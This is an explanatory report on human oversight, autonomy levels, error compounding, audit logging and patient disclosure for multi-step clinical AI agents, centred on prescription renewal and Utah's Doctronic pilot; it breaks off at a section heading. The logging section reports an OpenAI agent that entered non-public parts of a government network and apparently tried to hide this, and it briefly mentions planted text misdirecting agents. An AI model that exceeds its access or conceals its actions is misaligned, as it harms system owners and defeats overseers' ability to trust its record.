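# Human Oversight and Patient Disclosure for Multi-Step AI Agents in Clinical Care

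## Clinical AI agents, oversight and disclosure: the basic terms

A clinical AI agent is software, built on a language model, that pursues a goal in patient care through several steps. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests; ChatGPT runs on one. The agent looks up information, asks questions, operates other software and changes course according to what it finds. Health systems have begun to give such agents work that physicians, nurses and office staff used to do, such as answering patients' calls or renewing prescriptions. Human oversight means the arrangements for clinicians to approve, check or take over that work. Disclosure means telling patients that AI is involved in their care, and how.

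Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" inconsistently. They therefore included studies based on what each system did, regardless of what its makers called it. It also helps to classify products by what they do rather than by their names.

### Risk scores, chatbots and agents

Many hospitals run a program that uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory values to show the doctor a number, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) call this predictive AI in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. Usually, the program only displays the number, and someone has to look at it and order any follow-up, such as a blood culture.

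A chatbot that only answers questions has the same limit. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, call the output of such tools view-only: a user who wants an appointment gets a list of clinics to phone. An agent, by contrast, finds the clinics' contact details, phones them and compares their openings with the user's calendar.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, give the example of an agent whose goal is to optimize a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. They sort the abilities involved into planning, action, reflection (evaluating its own results) and memory. In a short review, *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional and classes human oversight as a deployment safeguard rather than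 a capability of the agent. Technically, an agent runs just as well without oversight, so a clinic that wants oversight has to build it.

A system that acts on its own is not necessarily an agent. Fan and colleagues cite an autonomous program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in primary care. They distinguish it from agents, which choose their next step as they go, because it follows one fixed path to one kind of result. Researchers separately grade how much a system may do without a human, using levels of autonomy.

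### Records, orders and signatures

An electronic health record, or EHR, is the software in which a provider keeps a patient's notes, test results, medicines and orders. An order is an instruction in that record, such as to give a drug, draw blood or refer the patient to a specialist. It takes effect when an authorized person signs it.

An agent reaches the EHR, and everything else outside its own text, through tool calls. A tool call is one request to other software, for which the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in the right values. To look up a potassium level, it picks the laboratory-results tool and supplies the patient's identifier, the name of the test and perhaps a range of dates. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested agents on 1,952 requests involving 157 imaging and biomedical tools. Between 5.5 and 19.7 percent of the calls that language models wrote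 contained invented content, and an invented value feeds into every later step. These models ran locally, so the range does not apply directly to the large commercial models that hospitals use through the cloud.

Some tool calls only read information, while others change something, such as by sending a prescription, booking an appointment or filing a note. Dinc and Ardic distinguish between recommending an action and executing it. They would let agents gather information and do preparatory work, but require explicit clinician approval before any high-impact action.

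In an ordinary American clinic, a professional's license determines what they may authorize. Physicians sign prescriptions and test orders, as do nurse practitioners and physician assistants within limits that vary by state. Registered nurses carry out orders, sort incoming calls by urgency (triage) and, in many practices, may renew certain medicines under a written, physician-signed protocol. Pharmacists check a prescription against the patient's other medicines before dispensing it, and can phone the prescriber or decline to fill it. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, which is central to the dispute in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Those laws were written on the assumption that the professional would be a person. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note, adds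 that some states have begun to make this explicit, including Oregon, which has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 1, 2026.

A delegated action is one that an agent may carry out without a human authorizing that particular case. The nearest precedent is the nurse's protocol, in which a physician decides once for a whole class of cases and a nurse applies the decision. Unlike an agent, though, the nurse has a personal license that can be lost over the result.

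### Renewing a blood-pressure medicine, step by step

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, has a week of tablets left and messages the clinic for a renewal. An agent handles the request.

1. **Read the record.** Through tool calls to the EHR, the agent retrieves the current prescription, the latest blood-pressure readings, the latest kidney and potassium tests (lisinopril can affect both) and the list of other medicines.
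2. **Ask the patient.** It asks about dizziness, swelling of the face or lips, missed doses, new medicines and, where it applies, pregnancy, in which the drug can harm the fetus.
3. **Decide.** It compares the answers and the record with the clinic's rules, then settles on renewing, refusing or handing the case to a clinician.
4. **Send the prescription.** It transmits the renewal to the patient's pharmacy.
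5. **Book a follow-up.** It reserves an appointment, and a blood test if the last one is too old.

Reading, asking and deciding change nothing outside the agent. Booking changes the clinic's calendar, but a phone call can undo it. Sending the prescription gives someone a drug. So a clinic might reasonably let the agent book on its own but require a signature on the prescription.

The agent also cannot take new measurements, even if the last blood-pressure reading in the record is eleven months old. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, published the objection that Doctronic's software, which renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted,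 that many of the patients he sees after six months have had some change in their history or situation. An agent that asks good questions will pick up some of those changes, but only the ones that the patient has noticed and reports.

The steps vary among real systems. Doctronic's system confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and then either sends the renewal or transfers the patient to a doctor. A pharmacy database lists drugs but does not include the kidney test or the last clinic reading. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to require access to the patient's existing EHR as a condition of the pilot.

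### Approval, review and escalation

Under **prior approval**, a human authorizes each action before it takes effect. In the example, the agent does everything up to the prescription, and a physician signs it before it reaches the pharmacy. Writers on AI often call this "human in the loop". The term identifies where the human signs off but gives little indication of who did the reasoning. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle of Doctronic said that doctors were in the loop in his company's first phase, "but the AI is still doing all the work".

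Under **review after the fact**, or "human on the loop", the agent acts first and a human checks later. The pharmacy receives the lisinopril prescription at once, and a physician reads the case that evening or the next day. The value of this review depends on its timing. Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether staff in such arrangements detect errors while they can still correct them. A patient who collected the tablets at noon may have taken one before the physician reads the case.

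**Sampling review** means checking a fixed share of cases after the fact. It saves a great deal of labor but catches only about the same share of errors. If 20 of 1,000 renewals are wrong and a physician reads one in ten at random, the sample will include about two of the 20 errors. That is enough to reveal a problem with the agent, but it does little for the other 18 patients.

**Escalation** means handing a case to a human because a rule requires it, the agent flags it, or a patient or pharmacist asks. In the example, a patient who mentions a swollen lip should reach a clinician immediately, since lisinopril can cause dangerous swelling of the airway. Escalation can be combined with any of the other arrangements. Its weakness is that a case that needs a human may not be escalated. To find such cases, a clinic has to look among those the agent closed by itself.

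Poursoltan and colleagues describe two further configurations. In silent deployment, the system runs in the background and staff see none of its output, which lets a hospital compare that output with what actually happened. In an automated configuration, the system does the initial work at scale and passes on cases that meet criteria the hospital set beforehand. People still resolve those cases and monitor the rest. They write that a human in the loop may permanently remain the right arrangement for many applications, so they do not treat the configurations as successive stages. They also define "human" as health system staff, which excludes patients. A clinic therefore cannot count a patient spotting a wrong dose as its own oversight, even though the patient may well prevent harm.

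### Disclosure and consent

Disclosure means informing the patient, while consent is the patient's agreement and requires both disclosure and a real option to refuse. A notice at the top of the message thread that an AI system handles renewals would disclose the agent to the lisinopril patient but would not obtain consent. Consent would also require another way to renew the prescription, such as phoning a nurse, that works before the tablets run out.

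Even with simple tools, doctors differ in whether they ask for patients' consent. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. Of these users, 63 percent routinely sought the patient's consent, and they reported that no more than a tenth of patients declined. It is less clear whether doctors who did not ask for consent still told patients about the software.

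### Where agents work now

Documentation is the use of clinical AI that has most clearly become routine. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the usual arrangement, as rolled out at Cleveland Clinic: the scribe records with consent, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2.3 million uses over 16 months. The clinician's sign-off matters because 32 percent of the British users reported errors often or always. Most scribes are barely agents, though, since they stop after writing a draft.

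Much scheduling software still advises a person. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes a system that reads a new cancer patient's chart and identifies the appropriate provider and time window for the staff who make the booking. The next scheduling agents may belong to patients. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reported that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems will have to block patients' booking agents or build their own.

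Insurance authorization has the largest reported volume of use and some of the weakest evidence. Prior authorization is an insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient receives it, and is unrelated to prior approval of an agent's actions. One vendor, Cohere Health, reports processing more than 12 million requests a year and approving 90 percent of submissions automatically. Xu and colleagues, who cite these figures, call for an independent audit of them and warn that the same kind of agent could find more grounds for denial.

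AI agents that handle patient calls are moving beyond the pilot stage in at least one place. On December 3, Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute was extending a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses had fallen by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures relief for the nurses, but it doesn't show whether the agent recognized callers who needed a nurse quickly, which matters more for a cancer center. The use of agents for prescription renewal is at an earlier stage. In Utah, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026.

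Headline figures on adoption blur these distinctions. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey that puts AI adoption among physicians at 81 percent, but that figure covers AI in general. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* reports on agents specifically. In its survey of American health system executives, published in January 2026, 43 percent reported piloting or testing agents and 3 percent had them in live workflows. Microsoft sells such systems, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand. The 3 percent figure has probably risen since.

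Many clinical AI agents are marketed with little published evidence. Xu and colleagues list 29 agents, from scribes to surgical robots, and grade the evidence for each. Twenty have no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine have early observational or simulated results, and none has a prospective study showing an effect in clinical workflows. Their search ended in October 2025, but Fan and colleagues searched until July 2026 and found that the research still consisted mostly of benchmarks, simulations and studies of old records.

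A clinic that puts an agent on its renewal line therefore has to decide largely for itself who must approve or check each step, from reading the record to booking the follow-up, and what to tell the patient.

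## What changes when a system acts in several steps

A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. If an agent makes the same mistake halfway through a prescription renewal, it bases its next step on that mistake and may send a prescription to a pharmacy before anyone has reviewed its work. Such a mistake could occur at any stage of the lisinopril renewal.

### What can go wrong in one renewal

The agent begins by looking for the latest potassium and kidney tests. *ART* (2026), an analysis of agents' errors on a simulated record system, found that they frequently missed laboratory values that were in the record. In other tasks they retrieved the wrong value, often because they mixed up the order of the dates. A search can also fail without an error message. Many programs query EHRs through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, and *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in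 Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that one malformed search term can return an empty result, which is the same result the agent would get for a patient who has never had a potassium test.

An agent can act on patient data that was correct when recorded but is now out of date. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centers, points out that an agent's information about a patient is only as current as its last synchronization with the EHR. If a hospital stopped a patient's lisinopril this morning because of kidney failure, an agent working from last night's copy of the record may renew the prescription. An agent can also use data that belongs to a different patient, such as one with the same name.

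The conversation with the patient depends on what the agent has read. Suppose a cardiologist prescribed a potassium supplement last month, but it is missing from the medication list. The agent has no particular reason to ask about potassium, and its general question about new medicines will reveal the supplement only if the patient considers it a medicine.

An agent can retrieve the right data and still produce the wrong plan. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on physicians' tasks in an EHR environment, describes a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a patient with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones from the adrenal glands. The agent retrieved the relevant diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It then interpreted a raised renin level as evidence of Addison's disease, in which the glands themselves fail, and recommended fludrocortisone. The patient had a different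 form of adrenal insufficiency, for which fludrocortisone is not indicated. The drug can cause high blood pressure and low potassium.

Then the agent has to send the prescription. *Cura 1T* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, reports that the untrained version often chose the right clinical action, but the test system rejected its order because a field was missing or a code was wrong. A failed action that looks complete is worse than a rejected one, which at least produces an error message. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tested general-purpose agents on everyday software such as calendars and email, and found missing, incomplete or misdirected updates in 95.4 percent of the failed runs, often after plausible intermediate work. In the renewal, the patient would read that the prescription is on its way when the pharmacy has not received it.

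The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose the agent sends a prescription, but the connection times out before any confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the pharmacy received it, so trying again may create a second prescription, and not trying again may leave the patient with none. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on a simulated record system, with agents built mostly on small open models. In 60 tests where the order went through but the confirmation was lost, one model created 51 duplicates when it followed an ordinary retry rule and five without it. Adding software that compares the record before and after each order eliminated the duplicates. But when the record was slow to show the new order, all four models tested with this software failed every time.

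A more capable model would face the same difficulty, because the error message is identical whether or not the order went through. The agent has to check the record to find out. Zhan and colleagues introduced faults that included stale data and the wrong patient's results. Across all the faults, unprotected agents failed between 32 and 68 percent of the time on tasks they had solved without them. Because the researchers caused the faults deliberately, these figures do not indicate how often such faults occur in hospitals.

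An agent can book the follow-up successfully and still leave a gap. Suppose the patient's blood test shows dangerously high potassium eight days later. The agent closed the case when it made the booking, and the physician whose name is on the order may never have heard of the test. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), written for the trade association of EHR companies, raises the same problem with insurance requests. When no human has checked what the agent submitted, it is unclear who should deal with a later refusal, or whether the patient's clinicians will hear of it soon enough to respond.

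### How errors add up

Suppose an agent handles a renewal in ten steps, and each step succeeds 98 percent of the time regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7 percent, so the agent would make at least one error in about 183 of 1,000 renewals. At 99.5 percent per step, the chance rises to 95.1 percent, and the agent would make at least one error in about 49 of 1,000.

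| Reliability of each step | All of 5 steps succeed | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 66.8% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Twenty steps is a realistic length for a task. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 simulated tasks from insurance authorization and care management, and people needed an average of 21 steps to complete each one.

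Real steps are not independent, which can make the result better or worse than the table suggests. It is better when errors cluster in the same difficult cases. A patient with a chaotic chart may cause the agent to make errors at four different steps, but that is still only one bad renewal. The runs by Chen and colleagues show a related kind of clustering, across repeated attempts at the same task. Their best agent completed 28.0 percent of tasks on a single attempt and succeeded three times out of three on 18.7 percent, or 14 tasks. If every task had carried the same 28 percent chance, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 2 percent, or one or two tasks. The 14 tasks account for two-thirds of all its successes. Newer models would presumably score higher, but there is little reason to think their failures would be spread evenly. Running the same agent twice and comparing the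 answers is therefore a weaker check for a clinic than it sounds, because the agent is likely to get the same cases wrong both times.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that gets an error message about a missing field may fill in the field and resend the order, but the calculation counts the first failure as final.

A step that works well in isolation may work badly in a chain. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), an interview study led from Stanford University, cites an experiment with several medical agents working in sequence. Agents that rarely invented information when working alone did so at rates approaching 14 percent once they depended on one another's output, because earlier errors left later agents without the facts they needed. Longer sessions also reduce reliability. When Chen and colleagues made agents carry out all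 the tasks in one session, the success rate dropped to 3.8 percent. A vendor therefore cannot calculate the reliability of a whole renewal by multiplying the success rates of its separately tested steps, and has to test whole renewals instead.

### Which errors a clinic can undo

The multiplication also gives every error the same weight. An agent could take forty steps to read and summarize a long chart, get several details wrong, and harm nobody as long as the physician checks the summary before using it. Sending a prescription takes only one step, but an error in that step could harm the patient.

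*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* gives research sites a risk scheme that assesses a system's autonomy separately from the impact of its action. One tool may write an internal administrative summary and an equally autonomous tool may write an explanation that helps a person decide whether to join a trial, but a mistake in the explanation matters far more.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, go further and tie an AI system's permissions to how well people can recover from its failures. They write about machines that act on the body, such as equipment for repositioning a patient. In their view, proven competence alone does not justify giving a machine more authority. They also ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences have a limit.

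The same questions apply to a prescription. The clinic can cancel the lisinopril renewal until the patient collects it, but after that it can only treat the effects of any tablets the patient has taken. A clinic can limit the consequences by letting the agent renew for only 30 days instead of a year. Detecting a wrong renewal is the difficult part, since it looks like any other renewal.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable to watch. The chapter accepts review after the fact only where staff can easily reverse the action, have too many cases to check each one, and have a reliable way to spot anomalies. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), likewise puts human review before any step that cannot be undone.

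Sources disagree about which actions can be reversed. Roberts and Kowalczyk consider many administrative actions reversible, which is partly why they expect agents to spread first in referrals, insurance authorization and similar work. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, an agent cannot edit a request once it has submitted it. Both can be right, because whether an action can be reversed depends on who notices the error and when. An insurer will usually accept a corrected request, but the correction does not undo a three-week delay to the patient's scan. One person whom Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed said that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where the next visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency room.

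Inaction can also harm patients. An agent that stops at every uncertain step is less likely to send a wrong prescription, but it may leave a patient without blood-pressure tablets over a holiday weekend.

### Five levels of authority

Once a clinic knows which actions it can undo, it has to decide which ones the agent may release by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for this decision.

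| Level | Name | Who puts the action into effect |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system only supplies information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A clinician, after considering the system's advice |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system, once a human has authorized this particular case |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system, within set limits and without authorization for the case |
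| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system, which also adapts its management as things change |

Each level describes one action in one workflow, so the same agent can have several levels. Duke's scheduling tool, which suggests a provider and a time window to the staff who book appointments for cancer patients, is at A1. An agent that prepares the lisinopril prescription and waits for the physician's signature is at A2. If the same agent books the blood test without asking anyone, that booking is at A3. An agent that raised and lowered the dose over several months in response to home blood-pressure readings would be at A4.

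One of the two most important boundaries is between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that need only the physician's approval. At A1, a physician advised to renew lisinopril still has to write the prescription and choose the dose and quantity. At A2, the system has already filled these in, and the physician releases the prescription with a click. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. People tend to accept a finished proposal (automation bias), so a signature does not prove that the physician thought about the dose.

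Moving from A2 to A3 removes case-by-case authorization. Someone has to decide in advance which patients, medicines and circumstances the agent may handle, and that decision replaces a physician's judgment about the individual. Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the design of Utah's pilot, in which physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterward. At request 251, the program moves from A2 to A3 even though neither the software nor its task has changed. Reviewing the case the next day does not return it to A2, because the prescription has already taken effect.

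Liu and Liu would have a clinic record, for each action, what the agent may do, under which conditions, and what evidence supports that much authority. If the conditions are not met, the clinic withholds the action, moves it to a lower level or suspends it. They write that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, and they do not treat A4 as the goal.

The scale is a proposal. Nobody has yet tested whether two people rating the same system would choose the same level, and Liu and Liu call for independent studies of this. Raters could easily disagree about Duke's voice agent for cancer patients, which answers calls that used to go directly to a triage nurse. One rater might choose A0 because the system gathers information for the nurses. Another might choose A3, arguing that every call it keeps away from a nurse is a clinical decision that no human authorized. The second reading seems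 better, because that decision affects what happens to the caller.

Competing scales number their levels of autonomy differently. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) has four levels for AI prescribing, with "supervised autonomy" at Level 3. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and has not yet been validated. A buyer therefore needs to know which scale a vendor is using to understand a claim that a product is "Level 2". There is more agreement that the important change comes when a system begins to carry out actions itself. The dental framework treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. A draft law that Utah published on November 24 also has a separate class for systems that carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, according to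 Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

### What a reviewer needs to see

A physician can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent's final output may be the least informative part of its work. Suppose the screen shows "Renew lisinopril 10 mg, 90 tablets" and an approval button. The order looks right, but the screen does not show that the agent's search for potassium results returned nothing, that the agent has already sent the prescription once and received no confirmation, or that approval will also cancel the patient's visit in March.

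To catch any of these, the physician needs to know which facts the agent is relying on and their dates, which actions it has completed, attempted or left pending, and what it will do after approval. The agent's output can omit relevant information. In the *PhysicianBench* run, the agent had retrieved a diagnosis code for the adrenal condition but left it out of its written assessment, so a physician who read only that assessment would have lacked a piece of evidence for questioning it.

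The information an agent retains about a patient matters more the longer it works with them. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes agents that would follow kidney patients across visits and keep an updated record of each one. A test result misread in March could affect every recommendation such an agent makes until the autumn, by which time people would be unlikely to check the result again.

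An agent can also reach the right outcome after making a mistake along the way. It may renew the right medicine after opening another patient's chart by mistake, and a reviewer who checked only the prescription would count that as a success. Roberts and Kowalczyk observe that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so the record of those steps has to replace the direct observation used with a human employee.

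Clinicians seem to want such a record. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The participants expected to hand over actions but remain responsible for them, and they wanted to know what the system had done. They hoped for less routine paperwork but expected new work monitoring the system, verifying its output and dealing with exceptions. These were mostly expectations, since few clinicians had yet worked with agents, but they suggest that a clinic should count reading time as part of the work an agent creates. A physician with twenty seconds per renewal can't make much use of a complete log of forty tool calls, so someone has to design a short view that puts the empty search and the missing confirmation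 at the top.

### Whose name is in the log

EHRs already record who opened which chart and when, but that record becomes misleading if an agent works under a clinician's login. For example, the log might show that Dr. Lee looked up a potassium level at 2:14 and signed the renewal at 2:15, and nobody could later establish whether Dr. Lee did either. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes logging an agent's activity in as much detail as a human's: which agent acted, for which patient, what it accessed, when, and with what result. Roberts and Kowalczyk add that the log has to link these entries in sequence, because isolated entries do not show how one step led to the next.

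A separate identity also lets a clinic give the agent less access than the clinician has. The renewal agent needs to read laboratory results and the medication list and to send renewals for certain medicines, but it does not need to read psychotherapy notes or order opioids. The chapter recommends enforcing such limits through the EHR's own authorization system, which can restrict a program to certain types of data, certain patients and a certain period. It warns that many vendors request broad access during installation because that makes the connection easier to set up. Narrow permissions also limit the damage when text planted by an outsider in a message or record misdirects the agent.

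Permissions help only with agents that the hospital knows about. In a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, 72 percent said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department (Bettelheim, *Health care's emerging risk*, Axios, October 2026). The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the problem. The question covered AI tools of every kind, so the figure for agents alone is probably lower.

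Bettelheim recounts a 2024 case in which an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had attacked the hospital, and the assistant did what such products normally do, but the hospital had never decided whether to allow the assistant in the meeting.

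Logs also need protection from the agent itself. In another case in the Axios report, from the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done. That agent was not clinical, but a hospital can guard against similar behavior by storing its logs where a clinical agent has no permission to change them.

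### How much autonomy agents have in practice

Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use AI in health care, and found very little delegated action. One participant, a researcher, called current systems "0% autonomous" and said a physician was always in the loop. Another knew of no system that would make a clinical judgment by itself. The team concluded that fully autonomous systems did not exist in clinical settings, and attributed this to safety, regulation and liability as well as technical limits. Products that vendors sold as agents mostly worked as closely supervised assistants.

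The participants disagreed about what an agent was. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tools, while people closer to patients tended to mean automating a workflow with fixed steps. Several thought the word was mainly marketing. Participants saw the best results in documentation and administration. One described a clinical use, an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. It cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

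Another participant illustrated the obstacles with a wheelchair order, which passes between nurses, doctors and administrators, each with their own forms. The researchers also list insurance checks, equipment availability and discharge planning, and conclude that an agent that only fills in the forms misses most of the work. This is another, larger example of follow-up that nobody is responsible for.

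Twenty interviews can show how informed people think, but not how common their views are. Most participants came from universities, technology companies and research institutions, and the participant list describes only two as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. The study included few frontline clinicians who had little exposure to AI, and few patients, administrators or regulators. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not observe any system at work.

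The interviews also ended just before the most prominent counterexample, Doctronic's renewal service, opened in Utah in January 2026. The service received 2,317 requests through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, so most of the completed requests do not show an agent prescribing alone. Other sources from 2026 suggest that humans still supervise most clinical uses of AI. In February, PHTI placed most commercial products in the lower two of its four levels, and in June *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* still described deployments as substantially human-supervised.

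Agents have advanced faster in administrative work. In April, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* described agents that submit insurance requests without a person triggering them. Healthmonix reported that four American organizations at a meeting in May described systems that had gone beyond suggesting actions to clinicians, though Healthmonix is a vendor and its account deserves some caution. In the Imprivata survey, 28 percent of organizations had agents in production, compared with 3 percent that had live agents in Microsoft's January survey. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap exaggerates the growth, but there has probably been some.

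The description "0% autonomous" is therefore out of date for phone calls, scheduling and insurance paperwork. It is still nearly accurate for diagnosis and prescribing, although Utah has approved a plan under which physicians would stop reviewing most prescription renewals.

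## Arguments for and against keeping a clinician in charge

People who want a human in charge of a clinical agent may mean that someone approves every action in advance, that patients and pharmacists can reach a clinician when they need one, or that a person or organization is answerable for what the agent does. A clinic can have one of these without the others. For example, a physician could sign every lisinopril renewal but be impossible to reach by phone, and a company could accept full responsibility for renewals that no physician sees.

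Official statements often fail to distinguish between reviewing an AI's outputs, having final authority over them, and being accountable for them. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* in October 2025. The statement requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect care. Yet its preamble accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". An agent that renews prescriptions on its own, with a human accountable for it, could therefore comply with the preamble but violate the review requirement.

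The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool and rejects its use as an autonomous decision-maker. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

### Information that the agent lacks

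John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", and that even routine care needs someone who can recognize when a case isn't routine (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). His point about context is an argument for having a clinician decide whether a drug is still right for a patient. That decision depends on the patient's present condition, and a clinician knows or would notice the part of it that is missing from the data the agent can read.

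Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, makes a similar case in Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026). He calls a renewal "an important clinical checkpoint". He would let AI gather information and identify exceptions but would keep the decision to continue, change or stop a medicine under professional oversight.

In its May 2026 memorandum on Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that a pharmacy database may lack test results, clinic readings, and diagnoses that a patient does not volunteer. The Office noted that it may also lack a hospital discharge summary showing that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active.

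The Office disputed that the clinician would have this information. In ordinary primary care, it wrote, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue, with limited review of recent tests, vital signs or changes in the patient's condition. Emergency doctors prescribe for people they have never met, sometimes relying on the same dispensing database. Telehealth companies have renewed long-term medicines for years, typically without records from the patient's earlier doctors. In most states, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may supply a regular medicine based on the dispensing history alone. Utah allows a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring a full record would therefore hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

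The agent should be compared with the care patients actually receive, but there is little evidence about that care. The Office conceded that there are few precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal. It also described queue approval as a recognized contributor to medication errors, so an agent that performs only as well would be matching a practice with known faults. The pharmacist's emergency refill is an even weaker precedent because it keeps a patient supplied until a prescriber is available, whereas the agent's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision.

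More importantly, the memorandum concedes that a text conversation with an AI has no equivalent to an emergency doctor's ability to examine the patient, or to a local pharmacist who may remember them. Data collected over time also matter most in chronic disease, because the right dose depends on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood. The Office accepted that the pilot covers chronic disease, and that neither one database query nor one AI conversation reliably captures such changes.

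The Office answered that the list of eligible drugs excludes those requiring routine laboratory monitoring. This exclusion reduces the risk but does not remove it. Later in the same document, the Office proposed that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, which were on the list.

The information argument is therefore strong when the clinician knows the patient or will find something out, but weak when the clinician approves the renewal from the same screen the agent used. In that case, connecting the agent to the EHR would help the patient more than requiring the clinician's approval.

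According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thinks the pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal, but warns that moving renewals away from physician visits loses an opportunity for preventive care. For example, a patient who comes in to renew blood-pressure tablets may also get an overdue vaccination.

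But queue approval involves no visit, so replacing it doesn't take away the benefits of one. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of the state's adults have no regular doctor to visit. For patients who would otherwise see a doctor, a clinic can require periodic visits without requiring approval of each renewal. The Office proposed this for blood thinners, with a physician visit at about day 90.

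### Someone to answer and someone to ask

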